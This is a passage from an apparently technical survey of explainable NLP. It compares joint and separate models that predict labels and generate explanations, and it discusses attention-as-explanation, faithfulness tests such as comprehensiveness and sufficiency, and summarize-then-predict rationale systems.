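One claim shows how an explanation can score lower on ROUGE and still be better. Marco Rubio had said that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, which PolitiFact rated half-true. The separate summarizer got the higher ROUGE score because it chose sentences that mostly repeated Rubio's statement, as the journalist's own justification had done. The joint model included the number of trial modifications that had been cancelled (699,924, slightly more than half), which a reader can use to check the claim.

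In another test, two annotators read each explanation and guessed whether the claim was true or false. Both were correct for 30% of the joint model's explanations, 24% of the separate summarizer's and 40% of the journalists'. Both said they had too little information for 19% of the joint model's explanations and 25% of the separate summarizer's. When annotators had to choose among all six ratings, the scores for correct answers fell to 16% for the joint model, 14% for the separate summarizer and 21% for the journalists.

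This test measures how well the explanations justify the correct rating, because the researchers compared the guesses with PolitiFact's verdict rather than with the joint model's own prediction. The model's F1 was 0.323, so its predictions must often have been wrong. In those cases, an explanation that pointed to the correct rating would have counted as a success even though it misled readers about the model's prediction.

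### Sentences for people and sentences for the classifier

Joint training lowered the ROUGE scores, although the researchers had expected it to improve both outputs. They suggest that the sentences that resemble a journalist's justification differ from the ones the classifier needs. If so, the joint summarizer began to favour sentences useful for checking the claim, even when their wording was less like the justification. They also note that a classifier trained only on the four target sentences scored 0.300, while the one that read the whole article scored 0.313.

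Both results have simpler explanations. Four sentences contain less information than 39, so a classifier would probably do worse even with the best four. A small network that has to learn two tasks may do one of them a little worse because the tasks share its limited capacity.

To confirm the researchers' interpretation, someone would have to find out which sentences the joint model's rating depends on. They could do this by deleting sentences from the article and measuring how much the probability of the predicted rating changes. If the interpretation is right, deleting the four sentences that the joint model selected should change that probability more than deleting the four that the separate summarizer selected, or four random sentences of similar length. The experiment would need several training runs, since a different random start can change ROUGE by half a point. It would also need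 a control model whose second task has nothing to do with fact-checking. If ROUGE fell as much in the control, competition between the tasks would be enough to explain the drop.

The same group later made faithfulness part of the training. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained a joint model to select sentences that support its own prediction. They also rewarded it for giving similar explanations for similar inputs and for explanations that reflect its confidence. On three reasoning tasks, this improved both the model's predictions and its agreement with sentences that people had marked. However, according to the thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), optimizing for these properties without human-marked sentences as targets did not lead to good agreement with people. This fits the idea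 that a model and a person can need different sentences, although faithfulness and agreement with people were compatible when the training included both.

### Rewarding explanations that lead to the right label

Liu, Yin and Wang (2018) had already noticed in *Towards Explainable NLP* that when the two losses were simply added, the explanations seemed to be independent of the predictions. They tried to change the training so that it connected the explanations to the predictions.

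One of the datasets came from PCMag, a site that reviews electronics. Each item has a long review, a score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and three short comments that summarize the good points, the bad points and the overall impression. The system condenses the long review into a list of numbers. From these numbers, one component predicts the score and another writes the three comments, which serve as the explanation.

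They also trained a second classifier beforehand to predict the score from human-written comments alone. It then acts as a reader during the training of the main system. Three probabilities matter, all of them for the correct score:

- g is the second classifier's probability after it reads the human comments.
- c is its probability after it reads the generated comments.
- p is the main system's probability, based on the full review.

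The explanation factor is EF = |c − g| + |c − p|, and training multiplies the ordinary loss for each review by 1 + EF. Suppose g is 0.8 and p is 0.7. If the generated comments are confusing and c is only 0.3, EF is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the loss nearly doubles. If the comments bring c to 0.75, EF is 0.1 and the loss rises by only 10%.

The formula works less well when the main system is wrong. If p is 0.2 and g is still 0.8, any value of c between them gives the same EF of 0.6. Comments that argue for the correct score then get the same EF as comments that match the system's mistaken prediction, so EF does not reward explaining an error faithfully.

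The method raised accuracy on the PCMag scores from 42.6% to 43.7%. The second classifier reached 46.7% when given the human comments, so good comments make the score easier to predict. The method also gained one to two points on a second dataset of airline reviews, which had five ratings for things such as seats and food instead of written comments. Judges also compared generated comments for 100 PCMag reviews. They found the new method's comments more closely related to the score in 51% of comparisons and the basic system's in 42%, with the rest tied. The sample contained only reviews that both systems had scored correctly, so the comparison doesn't show what the comments are like when a system gets the score wrong.

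Comments can also lead to the right score without describing the product. For a Lenovo desktop computer that PCMag had given 3.5, the system listed "adjustable bulb" among the good points, followed by "attractive design". Mild praise like this fits a score of 3.5 even if it describes a different product.

### The label and the explanation as one text

*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) generates the label and the explanation as one text, without separate output layers. It builds on T5, a Google language model that handles every task by turning one text into another. Given a film review to classify, the model generates the word "negative". If the word "explain" comes before the input, the model learns to add an explanation after the label, for example "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Ordinary next-word prediction training covers both parts.

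On a set of film reviews, the 11-billion-parameter version classified 99% of the reviews correctly, and human raters accepted 94% of its explanations. On e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human-written explanations of whether one sentence follows from the other, raters accepted 90% of the model's explanations, compared with 78% of the human-written ones.

The model generates the label before the explanation, so the explanation can take the label into account but is still post hoc, even though the same network produces both.

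Some results suggest that a network can learn to label and to explain quite separately. When Narang and colleagues removed most of the explanations from the e-SNLI training data, label accuracy stayed about the same while the explanations gradually got worse. In another experiment, the model learned to label from IMDb reviews and to explain from a different collection of film reviews. Raters accepted 94% of its explanations for IMDb, although the IMDb reviews it was trained on came without explanations.

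Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" without giving the real causes of its prediction.

### E-BART and the case for a single model

Brand, Roitero and colleagues argue in *E-BART* that when a fact-checking system uses separate models for the verdict and the explanation, its explanations don't describe the system's own decisions. In their view, a single model trained to produce both gives explanations that reflect its decisions more closely.

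E-BART is based on BART, a language model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a claim and the evidence, and the decoder writes an explanation. A small classifier then predicts the verdict from the decoder's internal state at the end of the explanation. This reverses the order in WT5, so the explanation could influence the verdict, but it doesn't have to, because the decoder can still draw on the claim and the evidence directly. As in the 2020 fact-checking model, the training loss is a weighted sum of one penalty for the explanation and one for the verdict.

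The main training data was e-FEVER, which adds explanations to a set of claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The language model GPT-3 wrote these explanations, so E-BART learned to imitate another model's account of the evidence. On the original FEVER claims, E-BART labelled 75.1% correctly, compared with 72.1% for an earlier system that used the same method of finding evidence. On e-SNLI, it labelled 90.1% correctly, two percentage points below the best model that gave no explanations.

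The most useful experiment compares E-BART with two separate BART models, one for the verdict and one for the explanation. On claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, the separate classifier was slightly more accurate, at 88.1% against 87.2% for E-BART. Brand and colleagues then trained another model to predict a verdict from only the claim and an explanation. Its prediction matched the verdict of the system that wrote the explanation 91.8% of the time for E-BART and 90.4% for the separate models.

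Brand and colleagues call this result some evidence for joint models but "not conclusive proof". The case is weaker still because the separate models' verdicts and explanations matched nine times out of ten, even though the models share no trained parameters. Both models received the same evidence and were usually right, which is enough to make their outputs agree. E-BART's extra 1.4 points need not come from shared parameters either, because its classifier uses the decoder's state after the explanation, while the separate classifier receives no explanation.

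Training one model to produce both outputs didn't prevent contradictions between the label and the summary either. E-BART correctly predicted that the evidence supported the claim that CBS aired *The Millers*. Its explanation stated that the series aired on CBS but then added that "it does not say whether it was the network that aired it".

### What E-BART's explanations did for readers

Brand and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 52 claims, half of them false. Ten people judged each claim. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw E-BART's explanations.

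| Judgments out of 260 | Claim only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that workers believed | 122 | 93 |
| True claims that workers doubted | 34 | 47 |

The explanations raised the share of correct judgments from 70% to 73%. (The paper reports 74%, but its counts come to 73%.) The explanations made people more sceptical of both true and false claims. A majority vote among the ten workers was right for 47 of the 52 claims with explanations and for 43 without them.

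*A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Roitero, Soprano and Demartini, 2022) extended the study, and the thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) gives the details. Workers who saw the dataset's own explanations were right 64% of the time, less often than those who saw no explanation. The explanations may not have caused this difference. E-BART's explanation was sometimes identical to the dataset's, so the researchers had to draw new claims for part of the study, and the groups may have judged claims of different difficulty. Agreement among the workers was also low, with alpha between 0.10 and 0.24.

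None of the groups saw explanations from the separate BART models, so the study can't show whether joint training made any difference to readers.

The extended work also adjusted E-BART's confidence scores, which cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 11.4 percentage points to 1.6. The adjusted scores help with errors that the explanation doesn't reveal. For example, E-BART wrongly accepted the claim that Henry III took the throne at the age of two. Its explanation gave only the dates of Henry's birth and death, but its adjusted confidence was just 0.43.

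### Whether shared parameters make an explanation faithful

The argument behind joint training has several steps, which the papers mostly leave implicit:

1. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the information that led the model to its label.
2. In a joint model, the same parameters compute the features behind both the label and the explanation.
3. Any information that led to the label was therefore available when the model produced the explanation.
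4. Because the model learned both tasks together, its explanation uses that information.
5. The explanation is therefore faithful.

By design, the label and the explanation share at least most of the network's parameters, so the information behind the label was probably available when the model wrote the explanation. That doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses this information. Training rewards the explanation for resembling what a person or GPT-3 wrote, and those writers didn't know what the classifier relied on.

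The boat review shows how the step can fail. Suppose the shared layers turn each review into two numbers, *b* for how much it mentions boats and *c* for how much it complains about the plot. The label depends only on *b* and the summary only on *c*. When boats and bad plots go together in the training reviews, the two outputs always agree, and the joint loss is as low as it can be. If someone then changes "boat" to "car", the label flips to positive but the summary still describes a confused plot, even though the same shared layers compute both numbers.

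Defenders of joint models can reply that this is only a possibility, and that real models can be tested for it. Wiegreffe and colleagues, who had made the same objection, tested T5 models of the WT5 type by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the input. If the labels got worse while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected. In the test, the labels and explanations got worse together. For example, when asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model kept answering "have fun", with a sensible explanation, up to a moderate level of noise. At the next level, both the answer and the explanation became gibberish.

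They also identified the input words that mattered most for the label, blanked them out and retrained the model. This hurt the explanations more than blanking out random words did. Blanking out the words that mattered for the explanation also hurt the labels.

These results make it unlikely that the label and explanation are completely separate, at least in those models, but they could still be partly separate. Enough noise ruins the input for any computation, so two unrelated networks might also fail at about the same point. The label and explanation could also share most of their important words while the label depended on one more word, such as "boat". Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

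### Comparing joint and separate models directly

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on joint and separate models. They inserted words that changed the model's label and checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. In one example, they added "blue" to describe the suit in a sentence about "a tall person in a suit". The label changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the explanation was still about the person's height.

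On three datasets, the joint models failed this test 0.5 to 9 percentage points less often than comparable separate models. That is a point in favour of sharing, but the failure rates were high everywhere. When an insertion changed the joint models' label, 49% to 86% of the explanations didn't mention the inserted words.

Another test built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the model gave it the same label. On e-SNLI, the joint models again did slightly better. On ComVE, where the task is to spot the sentence that goes against common sense, they did much worse, with failure rates of 37% and 40% compared with 23% and 29% for the separate models. The separate models were still linked, because the classifier received the explanation as part of its input. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking between this approach and sharing parameters.

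A more direct test would look inside one network and compare what drives the label with what drives the explanation. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, attempted this with six versions of Google's Gemma 2, general language models with no special joint training. They changed a few words of the input so that the correct answer changed. Then they copied internal states from the original run into the altered run, one at a time, and measured how far each restored the original answer. They did the same for the explanation. This gives two maps of which internal states matter, one for the answer and one for the explanation, and a similarity score of 1 means the maps have the same pattern.

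The average scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51, with larger models and those tuned for chat generally scoring higher. Each model used the same parameters for its answer and its explanation, so sharing parameters isn't enough to make the two patterns match. It is hard to know what score a faithful explanation should get, since writing a sentence may require internal states that choosing an answer doesn't.

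Recent work gives the explanation more information about the prediction than shared parameters alone provide. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to explain a classification by listing, removing or changing a single word of the input. These explanations are easy to check by removing the word and seeing whether the label changes. Training made more of the explanations faithful, and the improvement carried over to explanations of several words, without significantly changing how well the models classified.

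*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes G-TEx, a system that generates the label and the explanation as one text, as WT5 did. But the researchers first train a separate model to predict only the label, extract the parts of the input that mattered to it, and feed these highlights into the joint model through an extra layer. The explanation can then draw on evidence about how the label-only model behaved, though the joint model may rely on different words.

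## Summaries built from the sentences a classifier weighted most

Bacco and colleagues built two film review classifiers that score every sentence while predicting a label and copy the highest-scoring sentences into a summary. This means nobody has to write reference justifications to train them. One classifier takes its scores from inside the network, and these have no fixed relation to the label. The other averages its sentence scores to produce the label.

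### Two classifiers that score sentences

Both systems split a review into sentences and use RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They process only the first 15 sentences, so later ones can't affect the label or appear in the summary. About three quarters of the training reviews have 15 sentences or fewer.

The system called ExHiT places a second, much smaller transformer on top of RoBERTa. A transformer is a network that updates its representation of each item in a sequence by mixing in information from the other items. *Attention* is the mechanism that sets the proportions of the mixture. The network computes a weight α for each item, and the weights add up to 1. If h₁ to hₙ are the lists of numbers that represent the items, the result is:

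mixture = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

ExHiT's second transformer applies attention to sentences. ExHiT averages the attention weights for each sentence and puts the sentences with the highest averages into the summary. Another layer predicts the label from the mixtures of sentence representations that attention produces, but it doesn't receive the weights themselves.

The other system, SCC, classifies each sentence separately, without a second transformer. It gives each sentence one probability for "negative" and one for "positive", averages each label's probabilities over the review, and picks the label with the larger average. The summary consists of the sentences with the highest probability for that label.

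### A worked example with five sentences

Suppose SCC gives the five sentences of a review these scores for "negative": 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. For simplicity, assume a review is labeled negative if its average score is above 0.5. The average is 3.0 ÷ 5 = 0.6, so the label is negative. A two-sentence summary contains the sentences that scored 0.9 and 0.8. Without them, the average is 1.3 ÷ 3 = 0.43, and the label changes to positive.

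SCC's actual rule compares the two labels' average probabilities and has no threshold. If the two probabilities for each sentence add up to 1, the average for "positive" is 0.4 for the full review and 0.57 without the top two sentences, so the labels are the same as before. The two rules always agree when there are two labels, but with three or more, SCC's rule could choose a label with an average well below 0.5.

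Anyone with the sentence scores can recompute the label and see how much each sentence contributed. But RoBERTa produces the scores, and the summary doesn't explain why a sentence got its score. If "By the last act I no longer cared who had stolen the boat" scores 0.9 because of the word "boat", readers will assume that the reviewer's boredom produced the score.

The summary can also make a few sentences look more important than they were. If a review has three sentences scored 0.9 and twelve scored 0.55, its average is 0.62, and the summary shows the three harsh sentences. Without them, the average would be 0.55 and the label would still be negative. Most of the total came from the twelve milder complaints, which the summary leaves out.

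### Accuracy and agreement with human summaries

SCC, the simpler design, chose the right label for 93.5% of the IMDB test reviews. ExHiT did so for 92.3% to 92.8%, depending on how it combined the sentence representations. Bacco and colleagues suggest that ExHiT might do better on tasks where the meaning of a sentence depends more on its context.

To judge the summaries, four annotators picked the three most important sentences in each of 150 reviews, 100 of them from the test set. Their agreement on the test reviews was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61). The researchers then collected the sentences that at least one, two or three annotators had picked, took the same number of top-ranked sentences from each system, and counted how many matched. The table gives the test results as percentages and includes two variants of ExHiT from the journal version, *Explainable sentiment analysis*.

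| System | Correct labels | Match, at least 1 annotator | Match, at least 2 | Match, at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExHiT, basic | 92.6 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 46.6 |
| ExHiT with sentence mask and positions | 92.7 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 55.6 |
| ExHiT with RoBERTa frozen | 89.5 | 63.4 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| SCC | 93.5 | 70.7 | 65.2 | 55.2 |

A summary can score badly here and still support the label. For one negative review, SCC picked none of the sentences that at least three annotators had picked, but its own choices were just as negative. The journal version therefore adds a metric that needs no human summaries made in advance. It still needs human work, because annotators have to label every sentence of the finished summaries as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). They did this without seeing the system's prediction, and with the sentences from all the reviews shuffled together. If c is the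 predicted label (1 or −1) and s is the annotator's label for a sentence, the score is:

score = 1 − ½ × (average of |c − s| over the sentences)

If the prediction is negative and the summary has two negative sentences and one neutral one, the differences are 0, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.83. A summary of only neutral sentences gets 0.5. On the test reviews, SCC scored 92.7%, compared with 78.3% for the basic ExHiT and 86.5% for ExHiT with the mask and positions.

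A quarter of the sentences in summaries from the basic ExHiT were neutral. Many of the neutral sentences in both systems' summaries retold the plot. Others made sense only in context. For example, "You'll be glad you did" followed advice to avoid the film in the original review.

### Attention to empty sentences

The two ExHiT variants come from an ablation study, an experiment in which researchers add or remove parts of a system to see what each does. The basic version pads reviews shorter than 15 sentences with empty sentences, and its second transformer can give these attention too. In one review of 13 sentences, it ranked the two empty ones fourth and fifth, ahead of ten real sentences. The researchers deleted empty sentences from the rankings before measuring overlap, so they didn't take up places in the summaries.

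Masking empty sentences and adding information about each sentence's position together raised the overlap with human choices by 9 to 16 points, while accuracy hardly changed. Freezing RoBERTa, so that only the layers above it were trained, lowered accuracy by three points and raised the overlap in two of the three comparisons.

The researchers suggest that without the mask, the network uses other features of the text, which work just as well for classification but are harder for people to interpret. If so, the basic version's odd summaries may have accurately reflected how it classified texts, and the mask may have produced a different classifier rather than a better explanation of the original one. The attention weights may also have had little to do with the label in either version, and the overlap scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

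High overlap shows that people would accept the selected sentences as reasons for the label, but not what the classifiers relied on, because the annotators saw only the review and its label. The sample also excluded every review that either system mislabelled. The researchers think SCC may have an advantage because its task, judging single sentences, resembles what the annotators did.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether explanations that match human choices also reflect a model's behaviour better. For three language models, they measured how much the machine-selected words overlapped with words people had marked, and whether the selected words affected the prediction more than random words did. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong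 one.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

ExHiT's summaries explain its labels only if sentences with high attention weights influence the label. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption for single words, mainly in BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They argued that attention weights should meet two conditions if they explain predictions.

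One condition is that the weights agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word's representation, and with the effect of leaving each word out. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leaving words out. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, the gradient average was about 0.65.

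They suspect that the BiLSTM's correlations are weak because its representation of each word already contains information about the words around it. A high weight on "waste" may therefore reflect the whole phrase. ExHiT has a similar problem only from the second layer of its second transformer onwards, because each representation entering the first layer describes a single sentence. The first layer's rankings did generally match the annotators' choices slightly better.

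The other condition is that different weights should lead to a different prediction. In one example, a BiLSTM scored a negative film review at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. A reader who saw the original weights would attribute the label to "waste", although the network gives the same score with its attention on "was".

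Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one review at a time without changing the rest of the network. A trained network computes these weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest, so nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

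Their experiments support both sides. They first forced the network to give every word the same weight. Its F1 score fell only from 0.90 to 0.88 on IMDB and barely changed on two news datasets. They argue that if a network works almost as well without learned attention, its attention can't explain much.

They then trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while using very different attention weights. This worked on IMDB, where one such model had an F1 of 0.91 even though its weights differed from the original's by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that a model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention, although their method exaggerated how easy this is.

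Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. It reached an F1 of 0.905 on IMDB with the original weights, but only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights evidently pick out words useful for classifying reviews, but that doesn't prove the original model depended on those words.

Later work found that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the task and the model. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) concludes that attention weights are interpretable only when they are essential to the model's prediction. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a comparison of several tasks, which found that attention agreed with other importance measures when the model had two texts to compare, but did not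 give faithful explanations when it had only one, as in classifying a film review.

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues thought the debate was unlikely to end soon. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites an objection by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about attention when other methods are already designed to measure a word's influence. One answer is that those methods can fail too, as the tests below show.

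*Learning to Explain* (2026) uses human rationales to train a system that turns attention patterns into explanations, replacing fixed rules for reading attention. The explanations should look more like human choices, but they won't necessarily be more faithful.

### Removing the summary, or keeping only the summary

A more direct check is to change the text and see how the prediction changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales, uses two such tests. Let x be the review, R the summary, and s the probability the model gives to its original label.

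comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good summary should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's confidence drops when the summary is removed from the text, and low sufficiency, meaning its confidence drops little when it is given only the summary. In the five-sentence example, comprehensiveness is 0.6 − 0.43 = 0.17. Sufficiency is 0.6 − 0.85 = −0.25, so the model rates the summary as more negative than the full review.

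SCC will always do well on these tests because it scores each sentence separately. Deleting one sentence doesn't change the scores of the others, and the top-scoring sentences give the best possible result for a summary of their length. The tests would be more useful for ExHiT, where removing a sentence changes the whole mixture. Bacco and his co-authors didn't run them, so we don't know whether the sentences in ExHiT's summaries influenced its labels.

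The tests can also contradict each other. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative as soon as it finds one clear complaint, and the boat review contains two. A summary with one of the complaints passes when it is the only text left, but fails when it is removed from the review, because the other complaint keeps the label negative. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Keeping only the summary tests whether its sentences are enough for the label, while removing it tests whether the label depends on them.

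A summary can easily pass a test that checks only whether the classifier gives it the same label as the full document. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) describes a method that picks sentences by TF-IDF, a word-counting formula that gives more weight to distinctive words and doesn't use the classifier. The selected sentences were still sufficient for accurate classification. A long document often repeats the evidence for its label, so many different extracts will produce the same label.

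### Why deletion can mislead

Deleting text creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. If the score drops, the model may have lost important evidence, or it may handle strange text badly. Removing whole sentences does less damage than removing single words, but it can still change the meaning. For example, "You'll be glad you did" sounds like praise for the film without the warning before it.

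Basu and Chakraborty show how much the result of testing an explanation depends on the method used to remove the unselected words. In one of their examples, a model classifies "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". They keep these two words and test them against 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats. It is 92% when they delete all the other words, but 68% when they replace them with words from other texts, which produces "gorgeous a seductive an".

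The differences can be much larger on real data. For one Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, explanations from attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, so the same explanations looked good in one test and worse than random in the other. On IMDB, the win rate was higher with replacement (92%) than with deletion (71%). Basu and Chakraborty think cutting a long review to a fifth of its words damages it too badly for a fair test. They recommend using both methods and trusting the result more when the two agree.

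Their results also bear on the dispute over attention. With deletion on IMDB, attention had a win rate of 44% for GPT-2 and 95% for a Qwen model, so its ability to identify influential words has to be tested for each model. Gradients were also unreliable. Explanations did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 English set-ups that used deletion, and gradients produced most of these explanations.

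The same comparison can be made with whole sentences. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (2021) tests a search system by removing the sentences its selector scored highest and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number at random. Because removal can leave unnatural text, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes softer tests that keep each word in place but blank out part of its numerical representation, in proportion to the word's importance score.

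### Choosing the strongest excerpt

*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) describes a recent method, similar to SCC, for very long texts. The system cuts a text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores each excerpt for each possible label. SCC averages all its scores, but the main version of MIL-BERT picks the label with the highest score from any single excerpt and gives that excerpt as the explanation. In this respect it resembles systems that predict from selected text alone.

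The winning excerpt alone determines the label's score, but it can still fail a removal test. Suppose five sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 for "negative". If each sentence's score for "positive" is 1 minus its score for "negative", the highest "positive" score is 0.7. Without the top sentence, "negative" still wins by 0.8 to 0.7, so the removal test would suggest that the sentence hardly mattered.

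MIL-BERT can process texts of nearly a million tokens, and it outperformed earlier systems at detecting political bias in news outlets and predicting which trigger warnings a story needs. It works best when a single passage is enough to determine the label. In a test on celebrities' tweets, it beat the previous best system at predicting gender and occupation but did worse at predicting age and fame, which Cadigan and colleagues attribute to a lack of passages that clearly reveal those traits.

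It was also much better at judging whole news outlets (F1 score of 0.87) than single articles (0.39). A reader who takes a selected excerpt as proof that its article is biased could therefore easily be wrong.

The excerpt also doesn't show which of its words produced the score. Cadigan and colleagues applied a gradient-based method to one excerpt that the system had picked as evidence of left-wing bias, and found that the phrase "fossil fuel industry" strongly influenced the score. That phrase names a topic, and an article from any political side could contain it.

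## Answering from the summary alone

MIL-BERT takes its label from one excerpt, but it has to score every excerpt to find the winner. A stricter design leaves the answer to a second component, the *predictor*, which receives the summary in place of the text. With x for the text:

summary = summarizer(x)

answer = predictor(summary)

The predictor cannot react to anything that the summary leaves out, so it has to guess whenever something it needs is missing.

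### From selected words to selected sentences

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early system of this kind for beer reviews. It predicts ratings for a beer's appearance, smell and palate. Nobody told it which words mattered. Instead, training minimizes a cost that combines the error of the rating with a penalty on the selection:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and skipped words)

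The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. Six neighbouring words from the middle of a review add 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the total penalty, while six scattered words add 6λ₁ + 12λ₂, so the summarizer learns to copy short phrases. For one five-star appearance rating, the ideal selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model. This shows that the summarizer found the right topic, and the design ensures that the rating depends on the selected words.

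Lei and colleagues trained both components together, which is difficult. Each word is either selected or left out, so ordinary training cannot calculate how a slight change in the selection would affect the error. Instead, the system has to try selections and reinforce the ones that work. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found the results unstable and proposed a simpler method called FRESH. They train a classifier on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score the words. They then keep the top 10% to 30% of each text and train a new classifier on these snippets alone. The scores may reveal little about how the original classifier works, but that matters less because the new classifier makes the final prediction.

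FRESH reached an F1 of 0.94 using 30% of each film review, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read the whole review. On single sentences from film reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 with the full text to 0.81 with a fifth of it, which is only three or four words. People gave the right label 92% of the time when they read FRESH's unbroken passages from film reviews, and 84% of the time when they read random passages of the same length. Sufficiency is therefore easy to achieve when a text repeats its verdict.

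Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, selected whole sentences, which makes the result an extractive summary in the usual sense. Their system assigns each sentence j a probability pⱼ of being kept, and training minimizes:

loss = prediction error + β · Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

KL measures how far apart two probabilities are, π is the share of sentences that the researchers want to keep, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If π is 0.2, the penalty applies to every departure from 0.2, so the system departs from it only where this improves the prediction. The table gives F1 scores on three tasks.

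| Task | Full text | Selected sentences | Selected, with some human examples | Sentences marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |

The fourth column shows the results when people had marked the important sentences in a quarter of the training texts. Paranjape and colleagues write that this closes the gap with the full-text model. The gap nearly closes for two of these tasks, but for film reviews the marking recovers only 1.4 of the 7 lost points.

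The last column shows that a predictor can do better with a good selection than with the whole text, so most of the loss comes from poor selection. But the comparison overstates how good the human selections are, because people who mark evidence usually know the correct answer, and their choice of sentences can reveal it.

### Selecting sentences for a question

Summaries for question answering have to suit the question. *Answering while Summarizing* (Nishida et al., 2019) uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The system receives ten paragraphs, about 1,160 words on average, and extracts sentences one at a time. It chooses each sentence based on the question and the sentences already extracted, because the need for a second fact may become clear only once the first is known.

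The standard version of this system learns to extract sentences and answer questions together, and it can pick its answer from any of the ten paragraphs, not just its summary. Nishida and colleagues also tried a version that could answer only from the extracted sentences, and F1 fell from 68.7 to 63.6. Nearly all the correct answers were in the sentences that people had marked as evidence, but the extractor found only 83% of those sentences, and 59% when a question needed four.

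Extracted sentences also lose their context. One HotpotQA question is "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in a film based on what novel?" The relevant sentence from Wikipedia begins "His film roles include", so a reader who has only this sentence can't tell whose roles they are. A summarizer that writes its own sentences can replace "His" with the actor's name.

*Summarize-then-Answer* applied this idea to HotpotQA. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier model for a simpler task. The model generates an explanation of how two sentences are related, then predicts the label from the explanation alone, with a small loss in accuracy.

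### SuQA's two steps

Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize-then-Answer*, call their system SuQA. A separate ranking model first narrows the ten paragraphs to three, which include both necessary paragraphs for 97.4% of questions. Let q be the question, p the paragraphs, e an explanation and a an answer. SuQA then computes:

e = the text e′ with the highest probability P(e′ | q, p)

a = the text a′ with the highest probability P(a′ | q, e)

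The paragraphs p appear in the first line but not in the second, so the question-answering module works from only the question and the explanation. For the question about Charlie Rowe, the summarizer wrote that Rowe plays Billy Costa in *The Golden Compass* and, in a second sentence, that the film is based on *Northern Lights*. The module used these two sentences to produce the answer, *Northern Lights*.

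Good training examples are scarce. HotpotQA has 90,564 training questions, and people had written short explanations for only 2,379 of them. Inoue and colleagues therefore started with a model already trained to summarize news articles and continued training it on these explanations. The usual loss for this is:

L_ML = −Σ log P(next word of the human explanation | question, paragraphs, words so far)

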